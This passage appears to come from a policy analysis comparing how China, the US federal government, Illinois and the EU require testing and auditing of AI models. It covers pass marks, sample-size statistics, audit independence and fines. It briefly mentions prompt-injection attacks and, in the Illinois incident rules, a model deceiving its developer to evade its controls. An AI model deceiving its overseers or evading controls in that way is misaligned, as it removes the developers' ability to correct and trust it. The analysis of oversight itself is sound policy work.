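The 90% mark for answers is in the main text, but the sample sizes and the other marks in the table come from an appendix that is only "for reference". The main text also bars a company from using a website or supplier as a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

For intellectual property, the company needs a policy, a named person in charge and a channel for complaints. Reviewers interview that person, read the policy and put test questions to the service, but the standard doesn't set the number of questions. For personal information, the company needs consent from the people concerned or another legal basis, and separate consent for sensitive details.

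The pairing of data checks with output tests is the standard's main strength, because neither kind of check can replace the other.

The tests of a model's answers resemble a benchmark more than a red-team exercise. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly, and reviewers draw their sample from that bank. The standard requires companies to monitor for attacks such as prompt injection, but the scored test has no step in which a tester can react to an answer and try again. The score covers the model's output before any filtering, so it is weak evidence of how the finished product would behave.

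### What a pass does and doesn't imply

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. With that result, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 11.7%, treating the questions as independent draws from a large bank. A model with a true failure rate of 12% would pass one of the two checks less than 3% of the time. That chance rises to about 17% for a failure rate of 11%, and to slightly more than half for a rate of exactly 10%.

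The sample is therefore large enough to catch a model well below the pass mark. The weakness is that a model can pass with one bad answer in ten. Ordinary users should see a lower rate, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, while a determined attacker would probably see a higher one. In either case, a pass doesn't show that harmful answers are rare.

It is even weaker evidence about any one risk. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, including copyright. If a bank of 2,000 contains the minimum of 20 copyright questions, a random draw of 1,000 will include about ten. The model could fail all ten and still pass with 90 other failures. Chinese regulators could easily fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk.

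The check for personal information is much stricter because it tolerates no failures. If reviewers examine 4,000 random items and find none that contains personal information without a legal ground, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4,000, or 0.075%, on the share of such items. That bound is useful, but it would still allow 750,000 unlawful items in a collection of a billion. It also holds only if reviewers recognise personal details and can tell whether the person consented.

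The licence check is weaker. If a company uses 50 open-source datasets and one of them has a licence that forbids the use, a reviewer who examines five at random has a 10% chance of picking it. The reviewer also has to check only each dataset's own licence, so the check could pass datasets that Nexus would mark down because of their sources.

A company that misses any required result is "non-compliant". The standard itself sets no fine for this, so the practical penalty is trouble with the company's filing. The standard doesn't require the company to publish its scores, but it does require new in-house tests after every important update. Such tests would have been useful when OpenAI changed the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

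### Federal red-teaming policy before the Illinois act

For about 15 months, the United States required developers of the largest AI models to report red-team results to the federal government. The requirement came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also contained the definition of AI red-teaming that NIST's glossary still uses. The order set no pass mark, and the results went to officials, not to the public.

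The order also told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, describes exercises by members of the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working with AI. It advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. This guidance was always voluntary. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

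### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois is one of the states that have since passed their own laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its audit rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits begin a year later.

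From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as expert help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. It excludes information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, which is close to the baseline that Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure.

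The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and no provision obliges the auditor to test a model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly says that the auditor examines the developer's compliance. The title of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) inaccurately refers to "third-party audits of AI models".

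An auditor may still choose to repeat some of the developer's tests. The law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and requires them to have experience working with technical specialists in AI safety. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, an auditor might want to repeat some tests before accepting that the developer has complied. But an auditor who only read the test reports could probably meet the legal minimum.

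The law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to outside testing but doesn't say how much testing is enough, so much depends on what the developer promises. A developer that promised little testing and did it could get a better audit report than one that promised thorough testing but missed a step.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It isn't clear whether a joint business group such as Anthropic and Accenture's would count as a financial interest, and the state should decide that before the first audits.

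Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The METR and Redwood pilot gave readers no such right. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is accurate for whether a developer followed its plan, but less accurate for whether the model is safe.

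Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework, but a dangerous model isn't a violation in itself. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, so Illinois's fines alone are unlikely to change such a company's plans.

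Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would generally count only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model had deceived its developer to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches without such a threshold.

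California's 2025 act on frontier AI closely resembles the Illinois law but didn't include an audit requirement. California has since passed a law on auditors, and a developer that operates in both states will need to find out whether one audit can satisfy both.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms sound similar to those of the Illinois law, but nobody can enforce them in court. A company that breaks the accord risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, neither of which is predictable enough for a customer to rely on.

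The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because companies follow it voluntarily. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own.

### Who sets the test, who sees the result and what follows

| | Who sets the test | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
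|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, within the methods of the code if it has signed | The Commission; the public gets a summary at most | An evaluation by the Commission, a large fine, or withdrawal of the model |
| China | The standard sets the numbers; the company writes the questions | The company and, through the filing, the regulator | A finding of non-compliance and possible trouble with the filing |
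| Illinois | The developer writes the plan; the auditor decides how to check it | The auditor in full; the state and the public with redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Suppose a developer's plan is to run 100 attacks on each new model and release it if fewer than 20 succeed. Against one model, 15 succeed, so the developer releases it. In Illinois, an auditor would have to report that the developer had followed its plan, though a good auditor might recommend a better plan. In China, the 15 successes wouldn't affect the score, because reviewers would ask the model their own questions and score its answers. In the EU, the Commission could object that the plan fell short of the state of the art and demand changes. The EU therefore has the best means of dealing with a bad test, though it hasn't yet shown that it will use them.

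The retailer would learn little from the EU process, because the full report goes to the AI Office, or from the Chinese score, because the company need not publish it. The Illinois report should be more useful because it must describe how the auditor worked and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The retailer could then find out whether anyone outside the company had tested the model it rents.
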